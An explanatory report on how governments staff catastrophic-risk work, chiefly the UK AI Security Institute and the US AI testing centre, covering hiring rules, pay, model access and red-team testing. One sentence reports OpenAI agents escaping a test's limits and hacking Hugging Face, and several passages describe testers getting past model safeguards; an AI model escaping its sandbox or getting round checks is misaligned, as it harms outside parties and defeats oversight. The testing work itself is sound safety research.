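# Government safety institutes and agencies as employers of AI, biosecurity and nuclear experts

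## How governments employ experts on catastrophic risks

Governments employ many of the people who work on catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Their work includes maintaining warheads, negotiating arms-control treaties, testing new AI models and planning for disease outbreaks. The oldest US nuclear weapons laboratory opened in 1943, while the UK and the US only set up their first institutes for testing AI in 2023.

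In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, meaning a specialist in the most capable AI models. These figures come from the first progress report of the department's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which grew into today's UK AI Security Institute. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. By contrast, US nuclear weapons work employed about 10,200 scientists, engineers and technicians with skills critical to the stockpile in fiscal 2003, according to *Contractors' Strategies to Recruit and Retain a Critically Skilled Workforce* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress. A decade of cuts had by then halved the wider contractor workforce, from about 52,000 to 26,000. Part of the gap between the two fields exists because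 nuclear weapons design had been a profession for sixty years, compared with only a few for frontier AI research.

### Absorptive capacity

A government cannot always get more experts by spending more money. Absorptive capacity is how many additional people, or how much additional money, a field can put to productive use in a given period. It depends on money for salaries, posts that the agency may lawfully fill, qualified applicants, managers with time to supervise, and how long a new hire takes to become useful. The tightest of these constraints limits absorptive capacity, so easing the others does little.

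All five limits have affected the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and runs nonproliferation programmes. It had about 1,800 federal staff when GAO published *Actions to Recruit and Retain Federal Staff Could Be Improved* (2024). A 2018 study by the NNSA and the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's central personnel office, concluded that the NNSA needed the equivalent of 1,928 full-time staff, 320 more than it had. A 2020 study concluded that it would need 2,369 by fiscal 2026, but the NNSA planned to request only 2,166 for that year.

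Officials gave GAO several reasons. The White House and the Energy Department set ceilings on the budget request, and Congress then usually appropriated slightly less than the request. A statute also capped the number of posts from fiscal 2014 to 2022, but the cap cannot have been the binding limit throughout, because the agency requested 1,753 posts for fiscal 2020 when the law allowed 1,890. Too few qualified people applied for some jobs. The agency also could not recruit and train everyone it needed in a single year, so officials planned for growth of 4 to 5 percent annually.

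Between fiscal 2013 and 2022 the agency hired 1,736 people and lost about 1,700, so its hiring did little more than replace those who left. Officials in the nonproliferation office said some of their technical staff left because short staffing had increased the workload.

Management time is the easiest of these limits to overlook. Economists call the limit it places on growth the Penrose effect, after Edith Penrose, who studied how firms grow. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains that new managers need attention from experienced ones, whose number is more or less fixed in the short run, so a firm that keeps growing fast becomes worse at what it already does. Sensible firms therefore slow down after a burst of growth.

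A shortage of senior staff to supervise juniors also seems to limit hiring in AI safety. MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees' impression, which was not based on measurements, was that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell, so even organisations with funding hired people who needed almost no supervision. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, an older article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly observes that an organisation can have enough money and skilled applicants and still be unable to grow. MATS also found that some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved. A government agency can easily have both too few supervisors and too little approved headcount.

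GAO reported in 2005 that new staff at the nuclear weapons sites, often with advanced degrees, needed another two to three years of on-the-job training before they could fill a critical post. Security clearances, which allow access to classified information, were then taking one to two years, and contractors said that new employees could not get the critical training until their clearance arrived. Together, those delays add up to between three and five years.

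### The forms of employment

The traditional government expert is a career civil servant with a permanent post. Others do similar work on fixed-term appointments, and some of them keep outside jobs. Yarin Gal, for example, kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he became research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. Other organisations also lend staff to the government temporarily, as secondees. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the Taskforce on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit they had co-founded.

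Contractors sell the government a service and stay outside its workforce. Agencies can also hire an individual expert by the day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which first housed the US government's AI testing centre, pays standard daily rates of about $349 to $630 in 2026, according to its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). Managers start at the bottom of the range for the relevant grade and can go higher if they document the person's private-sector pay.

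The largest group in the nuclear field works at contractor-run laboratories and plants. Under a management and operating contract, the government owns the site, while a company, university or consortium runs it and employs the staff. Honeywell runs the Kansas City weapons plant this way, and Triad National Security runs Los Alamos. The Energy Department carries out 90 percent of its mission through such contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). GAO's *Additional Actions Needed to Plan for Science, Technology, and Engineering Facilities* (2026) counted about 59,000 contractor employees at the eight NNSA sites. That figure includes all contractor staff, so it is not comparable with the 2003 figure of 10,200 critically skilled workers.

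Laboratory staff work for contractors rather than the civil service, so civil-service pay grades do not apply to them. But NNSA must approve some additions to the contractors' benefits, such as paid paternity leave, and contractors told auditors that waiting for approval made it harder to compete for recruits. In *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024), GAO found that the contractors had generally hired and kept enough people to meet their staffing goals. At the time, NNSA's own federal workforce was hundreds of posts short of the needs estimated in a government workload study. This suggests that the form of employment matters, though staffing goals and workload studies measure need differently.

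### Civil-service hiring, grades and the exceptions

US law divides federal civilian employees into the competitive service, the excepted service and a small group of senior executives. The competitive service had about 1.2 million people in September 2024. Congress created it in 1883 to replace a system in which officials gave jobs to political supporters and personal connections. The UK civil service has a similar principle of selecting people on merit after fair and open competition.

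The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the ordinary procedure. An agency first analyses the job and lists the skills it requires, or confirms an existing analysis. It then posts a public announcement and waits for the deadline. Its personnel staff remove applicants who are legally ineligible (federal employees must usually be US citizens), check the rest against minimum qualifications, and rank them with tests, work samples or structured interviews. Until 2025 many agencies let applicants score themselves on a questionnaire, which is a poor way to find a specialist. The manager who needs the person sees a list only after the ranking, then holds interviews and makes an offer. Military veterans get preference.

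Most white-collar federal jobs are on the General Schedule, which sets pay by grade, from GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each grade. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists salaries in Washington from $30,249 to $197,200. An experienced specialist at GS-13 earns between $121,785 and $158,322. The top figure of $197,200 is a legal ceiling that applies from step 6 of GS-15 onwards. Without it, the last step would pay about $220,000.

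Excepted hiring is legal authority to appoint or pay people outside the ordinary civil-service rules. The official reason for it, given on an archived OPM page, is that competitive procedures are sometimes "not feasible or not practical". Agencies need not advertise most excepted posts on the government's jobs website, but they must still choose on merit, according to Graduate School USA's *Excepted Service & Appointments Outside the Competitive Service*. People in excepted posts generally cannot transfer into the competitive service without competing for a place. A separate power, direct-hire authority, lets an agency fill posts faster when OPM accepts that it has a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates, according to OPM's *Hiring Authorities*.

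Congress lets NNSA create up to 1,200 excepted posts in scientific, engineering, technical, contracting and programme-management jobs, up from 800 before December 2023. The agency used this authority for 756 of its 1,736 hires in the decade to 2022. It may set basic pay according to experience, up to $191,900 in 2024. That limit excludes the supplement for expensive areas, while the General Schedule ceiling includes it, so someone in Washington can earn considerably more than the General Schedule allows. Senior scientific posts elsewhere in government can pay up to $228,000 in 2026, according to a Federal Register notice.

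Exceptions to the usual hiring rules do more to simplify procedure than to raise pay, and agencies do not always use them well, so hiring can still be slow. OPM's *Excepted Service Hiring Authorities* (2020) found signs that managers and personnel staff did not understand the rules, and that agencies were missing chances to recruit highly qualified people as a result.

### What a state can offer, and what it can impose

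Some work, most clearly nuclear weapons research, is possible only inside a state or with its permission. Scientists at US nuclear weapons sites compress plutonium with high explosives, in experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, to learn how ageing warheads would behave. No private employer can offer this work or access to the classified records of past nuclear tests. Most outsiders also cannot see intelligence about what other countries or terrorist groups are building.

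Governments have a weaker monopoly on access to companies. Leading AI developers promised the Taskforce deep access to their models in 2023, but ARC Evals, a nonprofit, had already tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The Taskforce's access rested on the companies' promises, but a legislature can give officials the legal power to demand documents, inspect a site or block a product, which nonprofits lack. States also negotiate treaties, and an expert who wants to draft the verification terms of an arms-control agreement will usually have to work for or advise one of the delegations.

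Several conditions of government employment can deter or exclude experts. Some posts require citizenship, a clearance or a particular degree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, lists these requirements among the reasons that the pool of candidates for policy jobs is narrow. Government pay is also limited by the ceilings described above. Private laboratories can try offering more, although this would not attract everyone, since some people care more about the work. Experts who do classified work cannot show it to future employers. This may matter less in AI safety than in a university, because the managers MATS Research interviewed trusted a respected colleague's recommendation more than publications. The UK also has business appointment rules, which govern the jobs that officials may take after they leave. It applied these rules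 to the Taskforce, along with Treasury spending controls.

Political control is the drawback of government employment that an individual can do least about. On January 20, 2025, President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, with exceptions that included national security. In February he ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. From May, according to the Congressional Research Service, applications for most graded posts included an essay question on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. A change of leadership can therefore alter both the number of posts and the kind of person who applies.

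The nuclear cleanup office, which like NNSA is part of the Energy Department, shrank from 1,272 staff in fiscal 2023 to 856 in fiscal 2025. It has since won approval to hire 174 people to fill gaps, according to the American Nuclear Society's report on a GAO audit. A technical office whose specialists need years of training takes much longer to rebuild than the months it takes to cut.

### Whether a hire adds to a field

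Eleven weeks after it began, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, compared with three years in June, when there was only one researcher. This was a real gain for the British state, but it is less clear whether the field as a whole gained, because the researchers came from Microsoft, DeepMind and three groups that already studied AI risk (the Center for Human Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research). NNSA has a similar problem. It competes for staff with its own contractors, so hiring someone from Los Alamos may not increase the total number of nuclear weapons experts.

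*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* argues that because most research spending is salaries, extra government money partly bids up scientists' pay if their number cannot rise quickly. In the extreme case, where the number is fixed and the whole budget goes on wages, a 10 percent larger budget employs the same researchers at 10 percent higher pay. The paper's wage data showed a significant effect in this direction. *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?* (Behar and Mok, 2013) found that public jobs fully displaced private ones across a large set of countries. Its data cover whole workforces, so they are a poor guide to the effect of hiring a few hundred AI researchers.

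However, *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, cites a literature review which found that federal research spending stimulates private research and trains new people through graduate programmes. The two findings can both be true, because governments mostly compete for a nearly fixed supply of experts over a year or two, but over ten years their money can enlarge that supply if somebody has time to teach the newcomers.

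When a government recruits someone who was already doing useful work elsewhere, it displaces that work. Hiring a physicist fresh from graduate school may displace very little, but hiring a small nonprofit's only senior researcher, who was also supervising four juniors, may displace a great deal. Whether the field gains overall then depends on whether classified information, access to companies or legal authority makes that person's work in government more valuable than the work left behind.

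## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models, often before their release, for abilities that could cause serious harm. Its staff study cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people's opinions, and AI systems that evade human control. It began in June 2023 as a taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made it a longer-term organisation called the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

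### Growth in staff

At first the Taskforce measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, reports in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the total rose from just over 50 in September 2023 to 150 by November and 168 by January 2024. The total is a poor guide to headcount, because one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates.

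Hogarth also said that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers by early February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had over 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), next gave a figure in its July 2026 annual report, which put the institute's technical staff at over 100 (DSIT, 2026).

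It is unclear whether the institute met its 2024 target. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's review of its work that November, gives no headcount, and no year-end figure appears to be public. The team grew by about two people a month between February and May, a rate that would have brought it to about 45 by December. But growing from 30 in May 2024 to 100 by spring 2026 required an average of just over three a month, which would have brought it to about 53 by December 2024. The institute could therefore have narrowly met the target or missed it by some months.

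The 2026 figures also seem to conflict. In May, the New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in an article that also appeared in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the AI Security Institute's website lists "100+ technical staff" separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total workforce must be larger than 100. The newspaper most likely reported the number of technical staff as the number of employees. The website does not give the size of the other teams.

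### How it hired so quickly

The institute had the prime minister's support from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, who had recruited the department's first frontier AI researcher herself. The first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's domestic private office, which he had run, and Downing Street's data science team helped provide computing.

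Hogarth called the Taskforce a start-up inside government. Formally, it was an ordinary part of DSIT, and the department's top civil servant answered for its spending. But like a start-up, it had an investor in charge, researchers in senior posts, and one narrow task with a deadline, because it had to have work to present at the November summit.

Well-known early recruits made it easier to attract others. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth's team that it might hire some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later, at the same time as Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford. Jade Leung had already come from OpenAI. Hogarth then named them when appealing for applicants. Hiring senior people first probably also eased the institute's shortage of supervisors, a problem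 that holds back many AI safety organisations.

The ordinary civil-service procedure was still too slow, because AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment, describes how it helped in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. After the institute approached it in 2024, the Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to defined types of role. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its use of the approvals. The Commission was satisfied with the results, so it raised the number of exceptions and offered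 the arrangement to other organisations.

The institute only asked for help in 2024, so Class Approvals cannot explain its hiring in 2023. According to a letter from the Civil Service Commission (2024), departments could already approve other exceptions themselves, for up to two years, for posts below director level. In its 2024 *Response* to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute, some of them short-term.

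These appointments are quick to make but temporary, even for some senior posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom the institute appointed by exception for 24 months.

Candidates for technical jobs now send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page. The institute can sponsor visas and hire technical staff of almost any nationality, so it has a much larger pool of candidates than an employer limited to British citizens.

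### Pay and budget

Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance" as part of their regular pay. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to their pensions but nothing on the allowance, so a pound of allowance is worth somewhat less to an employee than a pound of salary.

Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000 in May 2026), according to The New York Times. That is almost the same as the General Schedule ceiling in Washington, and high for a British civil servant, but far below what AI companies pay. Many staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and some described the job as a "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares in the company to avoid a conflict of interest. Its value has since risen from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion.

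The institute can pay its leaders more. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertised a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for a director, and its *Chief Research Officer* advertised £230,000 to £240,000 for a head of research, at least £67,500 more. The research post also paid more than running AI policy for the whole department, for which DSIT offered up to £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The institute evidently found that it could not rely on civil-service seniority to set a leading AI researcher's salary.

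The New York Times reported £360 million in total government backing for the institute, while the institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years, but neither source gives the period that the larger sum covers. The institute also has resources beyond this funding, such as priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

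Salaries for technical staff are a fairly small part of the annual budget. If 100 people each earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, testing and research costs, and possibly the institute's grants to outside researchers, for which it can raise more than £15 million. The budget therefore probably doesn't limit the number of researchers. Limits on individual pay and the small supply of senior people are more likely to do so.

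### What the staff have produced

The institute first tested a frontier model before its release in early 2024. It had evaluated 16 models by that November and more than 30 by 2026. Its researchers combine several methods because no single test is reliable enough. They use automated tests with hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. Specialists then try to get dangerous help from the model in realistic scenarios. The researchers also run "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and the researchers measure whether access to AI makes them more successful.

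Much of the institute's work is trying to break the safeguards that companies build into their models. In April 2024 tests, even basic tricks worked on publicly available models. Two years later, staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. By then, they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The institute gives its results to the companies. Xander Davies, who leads the team that simulates attacks, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back.

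*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites DSIT's annual report and credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. That work is useful, but the count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the companies' own testers would have found anyway.

The clearest example of the institute giving ministers information they could not easily have obtained elsewhere is its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic had announced the model but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only non-American government organisation with access. Six days after the announcement, it published findings that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government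 issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat in the same month. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could also speed up a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister later told the House of Lords that the institute had also had early access to Fable, another Anthropic model.

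The institute also publishes research on trends across models. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 recorded the first time a model completed a cyber task that can require ten years of human experience, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In 2026 the institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters to governments because it limits how long restrictions on a closed model can keep its cyber skills from becoming widely available. Another study, published in *Science*, examined how chatbots change people's political opinions.

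Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, may do more for the field's absorptive capacity than any single test. The institute released it free in 2024, and other governments, nonprofits and some leading AI developers now use it. A small group testing models can start from Inspect and spend its engineers' time on the tests themselves. The institute has since released dozens of ready-made evaluations. It also ran the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety that involved experts from 30 countries, and helped some of the ten other countries that have set up similar institutes.

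### Access to models

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. At Bletchley, nine leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models. In May 2024, Research Professional News reported, the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" about access to future models. That November, Ilott and Leung announced that the government planned legislation to establish the institute in law and define its role. Two years later, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it still depended on the companies' goodwill.

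By 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major developers, but it lost access in September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The official reasoning was that these were American companies and the US wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was the second Anthropic model in a month that the institute did not get to test before release, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

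The interruption lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models.

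The loss of early access lasted only seventeen days, but the two weeks before a release can be the only time when testing can still change the product. The episode also exposed a weakness that a UK law might not remove, because a foreign government can pressure a foreign company not to cooperate. Early access is one of the main things the institute offers recruits in place of higher pay, so a longer loss would probably also have made hiring harder.

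Ministers have since promised to "legislate wherever necessary". They are considering how companies and operators should report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cyber security bill before Parliament. A duty to report would help officials learn from failures but would not entitle the institute to test a model before release.

### Training data, secrecy and Parliament

Accounts differ on how much the institute knows about how companies make their models. According to The New York Times, its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build leading models. The institute claims on its website that close collaboration gives it "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be accurate if companies discuss their safety methods with the institute but withhold training data and technical details. Researchers who can only test a finished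 model may still miss a flaw that would be obvious from how the company trained it.

The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected government agencies and companies. Ilott and Leung say the results often contain sensitive material, which is a reasonable ground for withholding something like a working method of extracting weapons instructions. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the institute's work, and other researchers may unknowingly repeat it. Ilott and Leung also stressed that the tests are not "government safety certificates". The institute never endorses a model as safe, and its results are meant to help governments decide whether to intervene.

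Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting answers. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to the institute's director (Byrne 2026, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, but nobody confirmed a meeting for almost two months. When the institute replied, it offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how Parliament expects public institutions to behave. The institute was changing both its director and its department during those weeks, which may explain some of the delay.

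Three days earlier, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking the broader question of whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A new department, a new director and unknown turnover

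In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital services to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* set out. A separate AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce, now drives the government's overall AI strategy from the prime minister's office.

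The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, and such closeness had helped it in 2023. The Civil Service Commission had granted DSIT the institute's enlarged allowance of hiring exceptions, so the Cabinet Office presumably needs to take over that arrangement or obtain its own. In November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

The institute has had three directors in a little over three years. Ilott left to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025, a few months before he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). He returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026. His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and former government AI adviser who had helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new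 executives to top team*. Leung, the institute's technology chief since 2024, became vice-chair in September and also advises the new AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

No staff turnover rate for the institute appears to be public, and the known departures involve prominent people, so they don't show how long an ordinary researcher stays. Of the three research directors in February 2024, only Summerfield still holds that title; the careers page now lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who helped to set up the Taskforce, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, had stepped back by February 2024. The institute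 has found replacements, including Pawan Mudigonda from Google DeepMind.

The missing figure matters more because some appointments are temporary. If all 100 technical staff had two-year terms and left at the end, the institute would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. The real number is probably lower, since some staff will have permanent posts or extensions, but the institute has not published the proportions. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, but at least four of them were only invitations to express interest. By November its careers page showed no open technical roles, so the institute did not seem to be trying to grow quickly then.

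## The US AI testing centre and its changes of name, leader and mandate

The US government's AI testing centre evaluates advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security and writes voluntary guidance on testing and securing them. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is much smaller than the UK institute, with a budget of $10 million to $15 million a year and probably 30 to 40 staff.

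The centre has stayed inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, under all three names. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, and the centre works in much the same way, testing models by agreement with the companies that make them. Neither those companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on the results, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

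### First hires and the threat of dismissal

Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the first director in February 2024. That April the Commerce Department named five more senior staff. The best known was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and joined from a nonprofit as head of AI safety. He still held that post in mid-2026, when Transformer reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

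In November 2024 the centre founded a network of government testing bodies whose ten members include the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

In February 2025, the month Kelly left, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, and many of the centre's staff seemed likely to be among them. Federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, when they are easiest to dismiss. The centre had only been hiring for about a year, so most of its staff were probably still on probation. A new agency is unusually exposed to this kind of cut because the specialists it has just recruited have the least protection.

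The centre survived, but its position stayed weak. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which called the centre's funding "precarious" and mentioned reports that NIST's offices were "crumbling".

### The two renamings

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI. The centre is now the AI industry's main point of contact in government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its other duties, which include comparing American and foreign systems and looking for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones.

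The centre's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention AI systems that escape human control, which the UK institute studies. The centre must also represent the US abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This work suits diplomats and trade lawyers more than people who test models, and it takes up some of a very small staff's time.

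A month after the first renaming, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended a long list of further tasks for the centre, but Congress did not fund them. The centre's appropriation was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The centre was renamed a second time because, in September 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He later explained, "It's not artificial, it's super." AI companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, so the new name does not describe most of the models the centre tests.

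### Three leaders in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of the centre in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The dismissal probably made recruiting harder. Most people with experience of building frontier models have worked for one of the handful of companies that build them, and candidates now know that they could lose the job over a former employer's quarrel with the White House.

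His successor, Chris Fall, had spent his career managing government science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and came to the Commerce Department from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after about three months.

Accounts of Fall's departure conflict. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. But NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, called him simply the director. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote at one point that Fall had resigned and at another that public reports indicated the White House had ousted him (House Select Committee on the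 CCP Democrats, 2026).

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later there was still none, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report also mentions other departures but gives no number. Raman still runs NIST, so he probably has little time to recruit senior researchers, which was one of the chairman's main jobs at the UK institute.

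### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyber attacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing centre.

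Ted Budd, a Republican senator, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that this came soon after the executive order, but did not claim that the order required it. He supported the NSA's role and argued that publishing the centre's research helps outside researchers build better tests and helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the officials to allow publication where possible.

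In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. Some of the centre's results may be too sensitive to publish, as at the UK institute, but that would not explain the removal.

The halt was also only partial, although ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, the centre judged that the Chinese company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to those of one from February 2026. Chinese open-weight models were therefore about four to six months behind on these tests, which roughly matches the UK institute's estimate for open-weight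 models in cyber skills.

Six days later the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week before. They tested it on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the UK institute also uses for American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

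NIST lists further work from the following months, including an item on a third Chinese model, guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. The draft is open for public comment until February 2027.

All three models in these later items are Chinese, whereas in 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. The halt may therefore apply mainly to assessments of American companies' models, to which the centre has the most privileged access.

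Some findings about Chinese models seem to have disappeared as well. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was to study whether those models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate. In March 2026 NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed a report called "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among the centre's work. Khanna complained in August that the latest evaluations no longer covered this kind of manipulation.

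The centre continued to test models privately. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that staff could measure a model's full abilities. Experts from other agencies can take part. The government can use the results even if they are unpublished, but nonprofits and universities cannot build on them unless they are published.

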